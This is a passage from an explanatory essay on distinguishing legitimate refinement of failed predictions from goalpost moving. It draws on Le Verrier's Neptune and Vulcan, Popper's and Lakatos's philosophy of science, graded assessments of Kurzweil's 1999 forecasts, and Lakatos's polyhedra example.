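# Telling legitimate refinement from goalpost moving in long-running technical predictions

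## Why a failed prediction may be revised at all

Goalpost moving means changing the terms of a claim after the evidence has gone against it, so that the claim survives. The charge comes up wherever people make predictions that take years to play out, such as economists' forecasts of inflation, engineers' forecasts of a technology, or researchers' claims about what artificial intelligence will do or never do. The charge is often fair, but people also change their predictions because they have learned something. When a forecaster moves a date, narrows a claim or explains what a word really meant, it can be hard to tell from outside which of the two is happening.

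In this report, a *revision* is any change to a prediction's wording, scope, date, conditions or meaning made after evidence against it appears, whether or not the change is justified. A *refinement* is a revision that counts as learning from the evidence. An *evasion*, or goalpost moving, is a revision that protects the claim without taking on new risk or giving up any confidence, whether or not its author intends this. Two episodes in nineteenth-century astronomy show why refinement and evasion are hard to tell apart, because the same man made the same move both times and got opposite results.

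### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and astronomers then realised that earlier observers had been recording it as a star since 1690. The old observations covered much more of the orbit, but Alexis Bouvard, who computed the tables of the planet's motion, could not fit them and the new ones to a single orbit. He dropped the old ones and published tables in 1821. He wrote that either the old observations were bad or "some foreign and unperceived cause" had acted on the planet (quoted in MacTutor's *Mathematical discovery of planets*). The new tables soon became inaccurate too. In a memoir of November 1846, later translated into French as *Explication des irrégularités observées dans le mouvement d'Uranus*, the Cambridge mathematician John Couch Adams put their error at more than two arcminutes and growing fast. Two arcminutes is about a fifteenth of the width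 of the full Moon, a scandalous error for the astronomy of the day.

*The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) reviews the explanations proposed for why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. Errors in the old observations could no longer explain the discrepancy once modern observations also disagreed with the tables. A comet strike around 1781 could explain one change in the orbit but not a continuing one. Neither a resisting medium in space nor a heavy moon fitted the data. The remaining explanations were that gravity behaved differently so far from the Sun or that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

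Urbain Le Verrier, in Paris, chose the explanation that required an unseen planet. He wrote in June 1846 that astronomers should consider altering the law of gravity only after they had examined every other cause and found it inadequate. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017) reproduces the passage. On 31 August he published the planet's orbit, mass, position and apparent size. He wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 18 September, and the letter arrived on the 23rd. That night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, found an object that was missing from their star chart, 52 arcminutes from the predicted place by Laskar's figures. By the next night it had moved, so it was not a star.

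Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune was only partly right. He had also given limits for the planet's average distance from the Sun, between 35.04 and 37.90 times the Earth's. Neptune's is about 30, and its mass is a little under half what he calculated. He had started from Bode's rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets, which Neptune does not follow. Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician, called the discovery "a happy accident". Le Verrier replied in 1848 that he had placed the planet too far out and made it too heavy, and that these two errors offset each other in the pull on Uranus, whereas nothing would have offset an error in direction. His reply narrowed the claim from an orbit to a direction. This revision was reasonable, because the direction was what he had asked Galle to check and, as Krajnović points out, the predicted orbit ran close to the real one around the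 time of the discovery.

The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun, the perihelion, moves slowly around the Sun. In September 1859 Le Verrier announced that the other planets could not account for all of this drift. He put their effect at 526.7 arcseconds per century, but the recorded times of Mercury's passages across the Sun, going back to 1697, required 38 more (the modern figure is 43). Those 38 arcseconds are only about a hundredth of a degree, but the timings were too precise for him to attribute the difference to error. He considered raising his estimate of Venus's mass by a tenth, but rejected the idea because a heavier Venus would have conflicted with the known changes in the tilt of the Earth's axis. So he proposed another unseen planet, inside Mercury's orbit. Since it was odd that nobody had noticed such a planet crossing the Sun, he allowed that it might be a swarm of smaller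 bodies.

That December an amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had seen a body cross the Sun in March. Le Verrier visited him unannounced on New Year's Eve, inspected his instruments, and reported the sighting to the Academy of Sciences two days later. The supposed planet was named Vulcan, but nobody ever confirmed it. Astronomers were looking for a body with about one seventeenth of Mercury's mass, at 0.14 of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and according to *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022), more than a century of searching found nothing close. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds without an extra planet, by taking the last resort of replacing Newton's law of gravity.

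The Neptune and Vulcan revisions have the same form. In each case a planet strayed from its Newtonian path, and astronomers kept Newton's theory by proposing that an unseen body was pulling on the planet. Form therefore cannot determine whether a revision is legitimate. Anyone who rejects a revision just because it adds an assumption must also reject Neptune, and anyone who accepts one because it resembles Neptune must also accept Vulcan. *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay on AI debates by gus1365199, uses Neptune as the model of a good revision and contrasts it with the epicycles that Ptolemaic astronomers added to keep the Earth at the centre of the universe. The contrast is useful, but it makes judging a revision look easy because everybody already knows that the epicycles were a mistake, whereas in 1859 the case for Vulcan looked like the case for Neptune.

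Vulcan also shows that a legitimate revision can be false. The planet did not exist, but it was a good proposal. The anomaly was real, proposing an unseen planet had worked thirteen years earlier with Neptune, and Vulcan should occasionally have crossed the face of the Sun, where astronomers could look for it. How strongly Le Verrier should have believed in it is a separate question; Chapman (2001), in *Le Verrier*, describes him as "flushed by his success" with Neptune.

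### Why logic does not settle it

The freedom Le Verrier used is a general one. Philosophers associate it with the French physicist Pierre Duhem, and the entry on *Imre Lakatos* (2016) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reasoning. A theory by itself seldom implies anything that an observer could check. Newton's laws do not tell anyone where Uranus will be next Tuesday. To get that, an astronomer needs *auxiliary assumptions*, further statements that connect the theory to the case in hand. For Uranus they look something like this:

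- T: Newton's laws of motion and gravitation are correct.
- A1: Nothing acts noticeably on Uranus except the Sun and the known planets.
- A2: The masses and orbits assigned to those planets are right.
- A3: The observations are accurate.

The argument then takes three steps:

1. If T, A1, A2 and A3 are all true, Uranus will appear at a certain place.
2. Uranus does not appear there.
3. Therefore at least one of T, A1, A2 and A3 is false.

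Deduction goes no further than step 3. Four statements can be true or false in sixteen combinations, and the failed observation rules out only the one in which all four are true. Newton's theory is still true in seven of the remaining fifteen. Astronomers explained the trouble with Uranus by doubting different statements. Bouvard suspected A3, Le Verrier dropped A1, and those who thought gravity changed with distance dropped T. For Mercury, Le Verrier considered dropping A2 by giving Venus a larger mass.

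Forecasts outside astronomy have the same structure. Someone who predicts a technology by a certain year also assumes that funding will continue, that no war or law will interfere, and that the chosen measurement tracks the thing of interest. If the year passes without the technology, one of these assumptions may have been false. Keeping the central idea and giving up an assumption is therefore not wrong in itself, and is sometimes correct. But a person can keep any theory forever by giving up a different assumption each time. Deciding whether the central idea or an assumption was wrong takes evidence about each of them and some judgement of how probable each was to begin with.

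### Popper's ban, and Lakatos's objection to it

Karl Popper, the philosopher who made openness to refutation the mark of a scientific theory, had known admirers of Marx, Freud and Adler who found support for their theories in every event. "Whatever happened always confirmed it," he recalls in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1962). In response, he held that it was unscientific to save a refuted theory by adding an assumption or reinterpreting it ad hoc, that is, purely to remove the failure.

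Popper knew that logic would not enforce this. *Falsifiability*, a chapter of his *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, lists four ways of rescuing a theory from a bad result: add an ad hoc hypothesis, alter the definitions, question the experimenter, or question the cleverness of the theorist. Popper admits that a theory's logical form never shows whether its defenders will use them. The ban is therefore a decision scientists make about their own conduct.

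Popper also forbids less than his reputation suggests. He accepts a new auxiliary assumption if it makes the whole system more testable, so that the system rules out more than it did before. He allows a definition to change if people then examine the result as if it were a new theory, but he forbids "surreptitious alterations of usage". He sees no harm in dismissing a single measurement as a mistake if it cannot be repeated. The Neptune hypothesis easily meets these rules, and the Vulcan hypothesis, as Le Verrier first proposed it, appears to meet them too.

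Imre Lakatos thought that the ban would still condemn good science. Mercury was one of his main examples. When astronomers couldn't find Vulcan, they were left with a well-measured conflict with Newton's theory and no working repair, but they kept using the theory for decades. By Popper's standards they should have counted it as refuted. Lakatos thought they were right to keep it, even though it turned out to be wrong. Copernicus's theory was another example. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Copernicus published in 1543, but the shift was too small for instruments to detect until 1838. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, remarks that scientists "have thick skins" and will call an awkward result an anomaly and work on something else. His examples come from theories that had been very successful elsewhere, which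 justified some patience, and thick skins have presumably protected plenty of bad theories too. Still, the examples show that sticking with a contradicted theory is not automatically a fault. To separate the good cases from the bad, Lakatos proposed looking at whether the revisions go on to predict new facts.

### Three judgements and six questions

People arguing about goalpost moving tend to conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether the claim is true, whether the revision is legitimate, and whether the person is honest.

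Whether a revision is legitimate is a separate question from whether the claim is true or its author sincere. Proposing Vulcan was legitimate even though the planet did not exist, and nothing in the story suggests that Le Verrier was insincere. The Copernicans were right that the Earth moves, but their defence was weak for generations because nobody could check their explanation that the stars were too far away for the expected shift to be seen. Lakatos held that it is not dishonest to stick to a failing line of research and try to turn it round, so long as the record stays public. But a sincere person can still commit an evasion, and a cynic can stumble on a good refinement. Catching someone in an evasion therefore does not refute the claim, and the claim's eventually coming true does not justify every excuse its author made along the way.

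Six questions, put in this order, deal with the revision:

1. What did the author predict?
2. What has the author changed?
3. What does the new claim still rule out?
4. How far should confidence have fallen?
5. Does the excuse for the failure stand up?
6. How has the whole series of revisions gone?

The order of the steps matters mostly at the start. A critic can't tell what has changed without first establishing what the original prediction was, and one who skips that step usually ends up judging a prediction the author never made.

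The verdict on a revision can be left undecided, because sometimes the information that would settle it does not exist yet. Lakatos said that his method "does not offer instant rationality". Le Verrier's proposed swarm of small bodies was such a case in 1859. It explained why nobody had seen a planet cross the Sun, but it did so by supposing objects that were very hard to see, and evasions often look like this. His colleague Hervé Faye immediately proposed an organised search for bodies inside Mercury's orbit. The swarm proposal ran a real risk of being refuted only if such a search could have shown that the swarm was absent, and in September 1859 nobody knew whether one could.

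## Establishing what was predicted and what has been changed

Le Verrier published an orbit, a mass and a position for Neptune before anyone had found it, so when Peirce called the discovery an accident, the two men could argue about the same document. Most predictors leave a poorer record, perhaps a line in an interview or one sentence in a long book. If the prediction fails years later, its author and its critics may remember it differently.

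### Writing down the original

A critic should start by reconstructing the prediction as a reasonable reader would have understood it on the day it appeared. That means writing down seven things, ideally before looking at how events turned out:

1. The text and its date. The earliest full statement counts, along with the sentences around it. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, assessed a book from 1999 and set its author's later work aside, because getting 2009 right in 1999 is much harder than reinterpreting the prediction in 2008.
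2. The confidence. If the author gave a probability, record it. If not, record the verb, since "will" and "may" make very different claims, and don't invent a number on the author's behalf.
3. The key terms, in the sense they had at the time. A "portable computer" in 1999 was a laptop.
4. The scope: which places, which people, and whether the author said "all", "most" or "some".
5. The deadline, and how exact it was. The instructions to graders in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* give the example of a pandemic. Someone who had predicted one "in 2018" would be wrong or nearly wrong, and someone who had said "around 2018" would be right or nearly right.
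6. The conditions. Those that the author stated belong to the prediction. Those that the author mentions only after the failure go on a separate list.
7. Whether the test was the target or a proxy.

The *target* is what the predictor cares about, and the *proxy* is the observable test that stands for it. Le Verrier's target was whether an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and his proxy was whether there was an uncharted object near a certain spot in the sky. A proxy can give a false negative or a false positive. The planet could have been real but too faint for Galle's telescope, or Galle could have found an unrelated body in the right place. So a predictor who responds to a passed test with "that isn't what I was talking about" may be telling the truth, and this problem comes up constantly when people use benchmarks as proxies for intelligence. Whether the response is legitimate depends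 on what the predictor wrote beforehand. Someone who wrote "if this happens, I was wrong" accepted the proxy as a test of the target and can't reject it after seeing the result.

Some texts contain no testable statement, so someone has to extract one. In 1961, for example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that artificial intelligence is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that a formal system can express but cannot prove. As it stands, this argument puts no limit on what a machine might do. Armstrong and colleagues extract from it the weaker prediction that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI systems. They also warn that critics will be tempted to overstate the claim they extract, and supporters to understate it. Lucas might well reject their version, and if it failed, that would count more against the extracted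 claim than against him.

### Criteria that nobody stated

Suppose a warehouse owner is deciding whether to sign a ten-year lease on a building with room for thirty human unloaders, and asks an engineer whether robots can unload lorries yet. The engineer sends a video. The owner asks for one in which nobody is steering the robot by remote control, and the engineer finds one. The owner then points out that all the boxes in it are the same size. The owner's target has stayed the same, because the question was always about the lease, and neither video helps much with that decision. But the engineer probably thinks the owner is moving the goalposts, and anyone reading the exchange might agree, because the owner described the target badly. People often do, since it is easier to see that an example is wrong than to say in advance what a right one would look like.

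A critic who accuses someone of moving the goalposts has to show that a later standard replaced an earlier one. Here the earlier standard was only a rough first description. The engineer could find out the owner's actual standard by asking what depends on the owner's verdict. If the owner replies "mixed freight, no operator, a full shift, for less than I pay in wages", the engineer can predict the verdict on the next video before sending it. If the owner can't give such a rule and each objection fits only the latest video, that suggests the goalposts are moving.

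A person who never stated a criterion can't have changed it, but they can't claim that the evidence bore them out either. Any criterion they state later dates from the day they state it. The defence is also much weaker for a published forecast than for a question asked in conversation, because strangers will have relied on the words. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher and one of the three authors above, writes in *Kurzweil's predictions* that if the author of a book meant something other than what he wrote, the fault is entirely the author's.

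The accusation of goalpost moving is fair when someone defends one claim with evidence for another. Colaço describes in *The Problem of Explaining Shifting Targets* how scientists do this without noticing. They set out to explain one thing, explain another, and then treat the explanation as if it were about the first. In Colaço's account, the two targets differ if there could be evidence for one that would not support the other, and if people who cared about the first would not care about the second in the same way.

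Nutrition scientists wanted to know whether eating turmeric prevents cancer, because cancer rates seemed to vary with how much of it people ate. Laboratory studies found that curcumin, a chemical in turmeric, acts against tumour cells. But food contains little curcumin, and sceptics doubt that enough of what people swallow reaches the rest of the body. A trial of curcumin injections could support the laboratory claim without showing whether drinking turmeric tea prevents cancer. People who cite the cell studies in favour of the tea are presenting a claim about curcumin's effect on cells as if it were the original claim about eating turmeric.

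Another case is Georges Ungar, who studied memory in the 1960s and 1970s. He gave rodents electric shocks in the dark until they avoided it, injected extracts from their brains into untrained mice, and tested whether the mice avoided the dark too. Ungar wanted to show that a learned association could pass from one animal to another, but he had observed only a change in behaviour after an injection, which critics later attributed to stress. He defended memory transfer until he died in 1978. Colaço thinks that if Ungar had acknowledged the difference between what he observed and what he wanted to show, he might now be known as a pioneer of research on how peptides carry signals in the brain.

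Colaço writes about explanations, but forecasters can make the same mistake. Someone who predicted that a drug would lengthen lives, and who now points to lower blood pressure as success, has swapped the target for a proxy. Changing the target openly is ordinary research, since people often discover that they asked the wrong question, but the forecaster shouldn't then claim credit for the original prediction. Colaço suggests asking authors which features of a claim they could drop before they would call it a different claim. The answer is most useful when the author gives it before the results come in.

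### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, described life in 2009 in some detail in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Several people, including Kurzweil, have graded those predictions, and their scores differ widely.

In January 2010 a blogger listed seven of Ray Kurzweil's predictions that looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions for 2009, of which 102 were entirely or "essentially" correct. John Rennie reports the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. By October the count had risen to 147 predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviews each one and counts 127 as correct, including 12 "essentially correct" ones that he expected to come true within a year or two.

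In *Kurzweil's predictions*, Armstrong first drew ten of the chapter's 63 predictive paragraphs at random and graded them himself. He then split the chapter into 172 statements and looked for other graders. Nine of the eighteen volunteers returned grades, each working through the statements in a separate random order on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, chose which statements to grade. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports both groups' results.

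| Grader | What they graded | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong alone | 10 of 63 paragraphs | 50% | 40% |
| Nine volunteers | 531 gradings of 172 statements | 43% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 204 gradings of 171 statements | 30% | 57% |

"Right" here includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true", and "wrong" includes "weakly false" and "ten years off". The rest were partly correct or impossible to decide. Of the nine volunteers' 531 gradings, 146 were true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false, 172 false and 58 undecided. (Armstrong and colleagues give the success rate as 42%, having added two rounded figures.)

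The graders disagreed on how many predictions there were, and the count affects the score. The book says that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel and that local roads are still mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treated these as two statements. One grader marked the first false and the second true, and complained that the second was trivial. The description of the roads therefore scored 50% despite being wrong on the only interesting point. A commenter on Armstrong's ten paragraphs instead required every part of a paragraph to be right, and gave Kurzweil between 10% and 20% where Armstrong had given him half.

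Much of the remaining disagreement is about the meaning of words. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings". He marked this correct because people carried phones and music players in their pockets, and illustrated this with a photograph of a travel jacket with eighteen pockets. A reader in 1999 is unlikely to have taken "embedded in clothing" to mean "in a pocket".

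He also marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct, by counting cameras, music players and games consoles as portable computers. He says the full passage shows he meant devices that "make phone calls, access the Web, monitor body functions" and so on, which supports counting smartphones but not cameras. The book said three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used". In support, he points to their use in image sensors and cites a forecast that one leading type would have 6% of the chip market by 2015. To find a dozen computers "on and around" a typical person, he counts the printer on the desk and suggests counting each processor core separately.

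The independent graders also had to stretch the meaning of words. The book predicted that software assistants with animated personalities, which people would talk to, would be "ubiquitous". Armstrong rated this weakly true because of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, taking "ubiquitous" to mean that such assistants were found everywhere rather than that everyone had one. A commenter objected that fewer than half of American teenagers owned a smartphone.

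Rennie's article suggests a test for interpretations of a forecast of change. If an interpretation makes the forecast already true on the day it was made, that interpretation is almost certainly wrong. For example, Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010. One could defend this by saying that smartphones and embedded chips had taken over their work. But BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002, so on that interpretation computers had already disappeared when he spoke.

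Armstrong tried to fix the meaning of predictions in a similar way through his instructions to graders, which *Assessing Kurzweil* prints in full. Graders had to ask what a word such as "routinely" would have suggested to someone in 1999, and whether a person who believed the prediction then could have profited from it. They were not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. But Armstrong allowed the predictions two extra years, until 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of them into a ten-year format.

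Kurzweil wants more leniency than that. He says that the book made predictions by decade, and that his critics think he is off by decades or centuries, not a few years. His example is a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation, by 2029. If one passed in 2033, Kapor would win the bet, but Kurzweil argues that his own vision of the future would be "essentially correct". He has a point about the broader claim that it would happen within decades rather than centuries. An honest record would show that this claim did well and that "by 2029" failed. The same argument doesn't help his case on the pockets or the cameras.

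A later exercise on the book's predictions for 2019 had the same problem. The most common grade for a prediction about cochlear implants was "true", but many graders called it false or weakly false, apparently because they understood "very effective" and "widely used" differently. The total also depended on how the grades were combined. According to *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, 14 of the 105 predictions were true by the most common grade, but only 3 by the rounded average. The lowest score comes from *Futurist predictions*, in which Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that an admirer had cited in support of the 86% figure, and judged 7% of them correct. That score isn't comparable with the others because the list was different.

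The volunteers' figure is imprecise, but it deserves more trust than Kurzweil's own because they had less at stake and worked from written rules. They were recruited from two internet forums, and some may have marked a prediction wrong because they had never heard of a product that existed. Armstrong also calculated how well an accuracy of 86% fitted his own sample of ten. It was at the 99th percentile of the range the sample made plausible, and still at the 94th after he changed both doubtful grades in Kurzweil's favour.

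None of this makes Kurzweil a bad forecaster. Armstrong and colleagues call 42% impressive for such specific predictions made ten years ahead. They think his model of steady exponential progress in computing did well but his self-assessment did badly, and they advise readers to pay more attention to the model than to his judgement.

### Kinds of change: Lakatos's polyhedra

With the old and new versions side by side, a critic can say what kind of change the author has made. The best catalogue of the options comes from mathematics. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, stages a classroom argument about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The claim is that if V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

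V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof by the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the surface is made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. One face has gone, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the sum stays the same.
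3. Remove the triangles one at a time, working in from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one corner, two edges and one face. The sum again stays the same. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

A student then produces a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside. Its outer and inner surfaces together have 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another student wants to scrap the claim, which Lakatos calls surrender, but there are other ways to respond.

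One response to a counterexample is to exclude it by definition, which is called "monster-barring". A defender of the theorem declares, for example, that a solid with a hollow inside was never a polyhedron. Campbell observes in *Grappling with Monsters* that this saves the theorem by narrowing what it covers. It also teaches nobody anything, because the hollow cube is excluded only for contradicting the theorem.

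A second response is to list exceptions. The defender now says the claim holds for all polyhedra except those with hollows. When someone points out that the sum is 0 for a picture frame, the defender adds "or tunnels". But a small cube on top of a large one has no hollow or tunnel, and its sum is 3. The defender admits each failure openly, but nobody can tell from the list whether it is complete. A cautious defender can restrict the claim further, to solids with no dents or holes of any kind. That is safe, but it excludes many solids for which the claim was true.

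A third response is to reinterpret the counterexample, which Lakatos calls "monster-adjustment". The defender could say that the student has miscounted because the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other, and each gives 2. This changes the interpretation of the evidence but not the wording or scope of the claim.

The last response is to find the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks and make that step a condition of the claim. Lakatos calls this "lemma-incorporation", since a lemma is an intermediate step in a proof. The hollow cube and the picture frame both break step 1. Cutting a face from the hollow cube's outer surface leaves the inner surface a closed box, so the two won't stretch into a single flat sheet. The small cube on the large one breaks step 2, because the face around its base is a ring, and a first line drawn across a ring doesn't divide it in two. The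 revised claim therefore covers polyhedra that flatten after losing one face and whose faces all divide when cut across. Unlike the list of exceptions, these conditions give a reason for each exclusion and let people judge a new solid before they count its corners.

The conditions still exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a cube with a square hole drilled straight through it. It has a tunnel and two ring-shaped faces, so it breaks both conditions, and yet 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. That suggests looking for a rule that covers every case, and mathematicians have one. If S is the number of separate surfaces, T the number of tunnels and R the number of ring-shaped faces, then for all these solids

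V − E + F = 2(S − T) + R.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F | 2(S − T) + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 2(1 − 0) + 0 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 2(2 − 0) + 0 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | 2(1 − 1) + 0 |
| Small cube standing on a large one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | 2(1 − 0) + 1 |
| Cube with a square hole drilled through | 16 | 24 | 10 | 2 | 2(1 − 1) + 2 |

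The solids that refuted the old claim are now examples of the new one, whereas declaring that the hollow cube is not a polyhedron would only have excluded it.

Adding conditions can also make a statement true but uninformative. A defender who adds a new condition after each failure, with no proof to guide the choice, is heading toward the statement that V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra for which V − E + F = 2. A useful condition avoids this problem because people can check it without first calculating V − E + F. For example, anyone can see whether a surface will flatten before counting its edges.

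### The same moves in a forecast

Forecasters make similar changes, but they rarely have a proof to go back to, only a rough account of why the predicted event should happen. Suppose a forecaster predicts that most taxis in large American cities will drive themselves by 2030, and when 2030 comes only a fifth do.

| What changes | Counterpart in Lakatos | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Date | None, as theorems have no deadlines | "Most taxis will drive themselves by 2035." |
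| Scope | Listing exceptions | "I meant cities without snowy winters." |
| Definition of a term | Barring the counterexample | "Cars that people hire through an app aren't taxis, so leave them out." |
| Reading of the evidence | Reinterpreting the counterexample | "Most taxis can steer and brake by themselves, so they do drive themselves." |
| Condition | Building in the violated condition | "Most taxis will drive themselves within five years of a city licensing them." |
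| Mechanism | Repairing the proof | "Insurance costs set the pace, so the cities with the cheapest cover will switch first." |

The new condition in the fifth row is useful because anyone can look up when a city issued its licences. If the forecaster had written "once the technology is mature", and the only sign of maturity were that most taxis drove themselves, the claim would have become as empty as the one about polyhedra. A change of mechanism can be the most informative, since it has implications for cities the forecaster hasn't looked at yet. It is also easy to invent after the event, like many of the excuses experts give for failed forecasts.

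Authors often make several changes at once, and each one needs its own entry in the record. Kurzweil's defence of his keyboard prediction redefines "portable computer". His defence of the clothing prediction changes how he reads the evidence, and his "essentially correct" rating changes the date. Le Verrier's reply to Peirce, that he had predicted a direction and not an orbit, belongs under scope. It looks much like a claim narrowed after the fact, but his letter to Galle had recorded the direction before the discovery.

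## Testing whether the revised claim still risks being wrong

Once a critic has written down the old and new versions of a claim, the next thing to find out is what could still show the new one to be wrong. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, gives the best-known test. He considers a series of theories in which each one repairs the last, by adding an assumption or reinterpreting a term to deal with an awkward result. Each theory must keep everything in its predecessor that observation has not refuted. The series is *progressive* if it also meets two conditions:

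1. Each new theory predicts some new and unexpected fact that its predecessor did not predict.
2. Observation confirms at least some of these extra predictions.

A series that fails either condition is *degenerating*. A critic can check for extra predictions at once by working out what the new theory implies. Confirming them has to wait for evidence, and Lakatos sets no limit on how long that may take. A new fact has to be improbable, or even impossible, given what people already knew. If someone sees one white swan and concludes that all swans are white, finding more white swans doesn't count as discovering a new fact.

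Lakatos describes several good and bad revisions of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. A glowing gas gives off light at particular wavelengths, which appear as lines in its spectrum. In 1912 the British astronomer Alfred Fowler reported a series of lines, apparently from hydrogen, that didn't fit the model of the hydrogen atom Bohr published the next year. Bohr answered that the lines came from helium, and predicted that a tube of helium and chlorine, with no hydrogen in it, would show the same lines, which it did. Without that prediction, his answer would have looked like an excuse, since it blamed the experimenter.

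Fowler accepted this but pointed out that the wavelengths were still slightly off. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, whereas the electron and the nucleus both circle their common centre of gravity. The correction replaces the electron's mass m with m/(1 + m/M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. It follows from ordinary mechanics and has no adjustable parameters. It shifts helium's lines relative to hydrogen's by about four parts in ten thousand, and Fowler had to agree that Bohr was right again.

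A later repair was much worse because Bohr's followers chose it to fit the measurements. Bohr's formula for the light from two-atom molecules contained n², the square of a whole number, and it failed, so they replaced n² with n(n + 1). Lakatos calls the change "sadly ad hoc". Wave mechanics, the theory that replaced Bohr's, later explained it, so an ad hoc revision can still turn out to be correct.

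### What counts as a new prediction

Lakatos at first called a prediction novel if it was unknown and unexpected, and ideally if a rival theory ruled it out. The return of Halley's comet and the bending of starlight by the Sun both qualify. The drift of Mercury's orbit does not, because Le Verrier had announced it 56 years before Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it. This was a serious problem for Lakatos's account, since physicists regarded the drift as strong evidence for Einstein's theory.

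The formula shows why they were right to. According to general relativity, the point of an orbit nearest the Sun advances on each circuit by an angle (in radians) of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)).

G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the long axis of the orbit, and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury, the formula gives about 0.104 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury orbits the Sun 415 times in a century, so the total is about 43 arcseconds, the drift that Newton's theory left unexplained. Scientists had measured every quantity in the formula for other purposes, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. But anyone who chose Vulcan's mass and distance to produce the drift couldn't then count the drift as evidence for Vulcan.

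Elie Zahar, a philosopher who worked with Lakatos, proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem that guided the theory's construction. Lakatos adopted the idea, and together they applied it to Copernicus. Astronomers had known since antiquity that planets sometimes seem to stop and go backwards. Those who put the Earth at the centre had to fit extra motions to these observations. If the Earth is itself a planet, no fitting is necessary, because another planet will seem to go backwards whenever it overtakes the Earth or the Earth overtakes it. On Zahar's account, this old fact supported Copernicus from the start. On Lakatos's earlier account, the Copernicans had no confirmed new prediction until astronomers saw the phases of Venus, more than sixty years after Copernicus published.

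Zahar's definition still needed tightening. Einstein had hoped since 1907 to explain Mercury's drift, so it was arguably part of his problem. But he didn't use the figure to build the theory, and that is what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) credits this distinction to the philosopher Michael Gardner. According to *State of the field*, a review of the debate, philosophers replaced the older idea of novelty with this one, which they call use-novelty.

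Use-novelty has critics too. It makes the strength of the evidence depend on what an author knew and intended, which the philosopher Jarrett Leplin argued has no bearing on how well the evidence supports a theory. Evidence used to form a claim can also sometimes support it well. In Colin Howson's example, an urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, and 620 are black. The hypothesis that about 62% of the tickets are black comes straight from the draws, and the draws support it strongly because nobody doubts how drawing tickets works and only one number is missing. A forecaster who patches a failed claim seldom has such a secure theory to rely on.

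Alan Musgrave suggested that a prediction is novel if it does not follow from the best rival theory, regardless of what its author had in mind. By this definition, the drift in Mercury's orbit is a novel prediction of general relativity, because Newton's theory gave the wrong figure.

It makes sense to apply both use-novelty and Musgrave's condition to a revised forecast. Use-novelty prevents an author from taking credit for explaining the failure that prompted the revision, and Musgrave's condition prevents credit for predicting what everybody expected. A critic can go by the date of the revision instead of guessing what influenced the author. Any result that was public before that date may have influenced the wording, so it is safest to count only later results, unless an earlier one follows with nothing left to adjust, as Mercury's drift did.

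### Three complaints behind the words "ad hoc"

People who call a revision ad hoc may mean that it adds nothing testable (Lakatos's ad hoc₁), that nothing has confirmed it (ad hoc₂), or that it doesn't belong with the rest of the theory (ad hoc₃).

A revision is ad hoc₁ if it makes no predictions beyond those of its predecessor, and so adds nothing testable. One example is declaring that a hollow cube is not a polyhedron. Lakatos also cites Galileo's idea that things on Earth naturally move in circles, which ruled out nothing allowed by the theories Galileo wanted to improve on.

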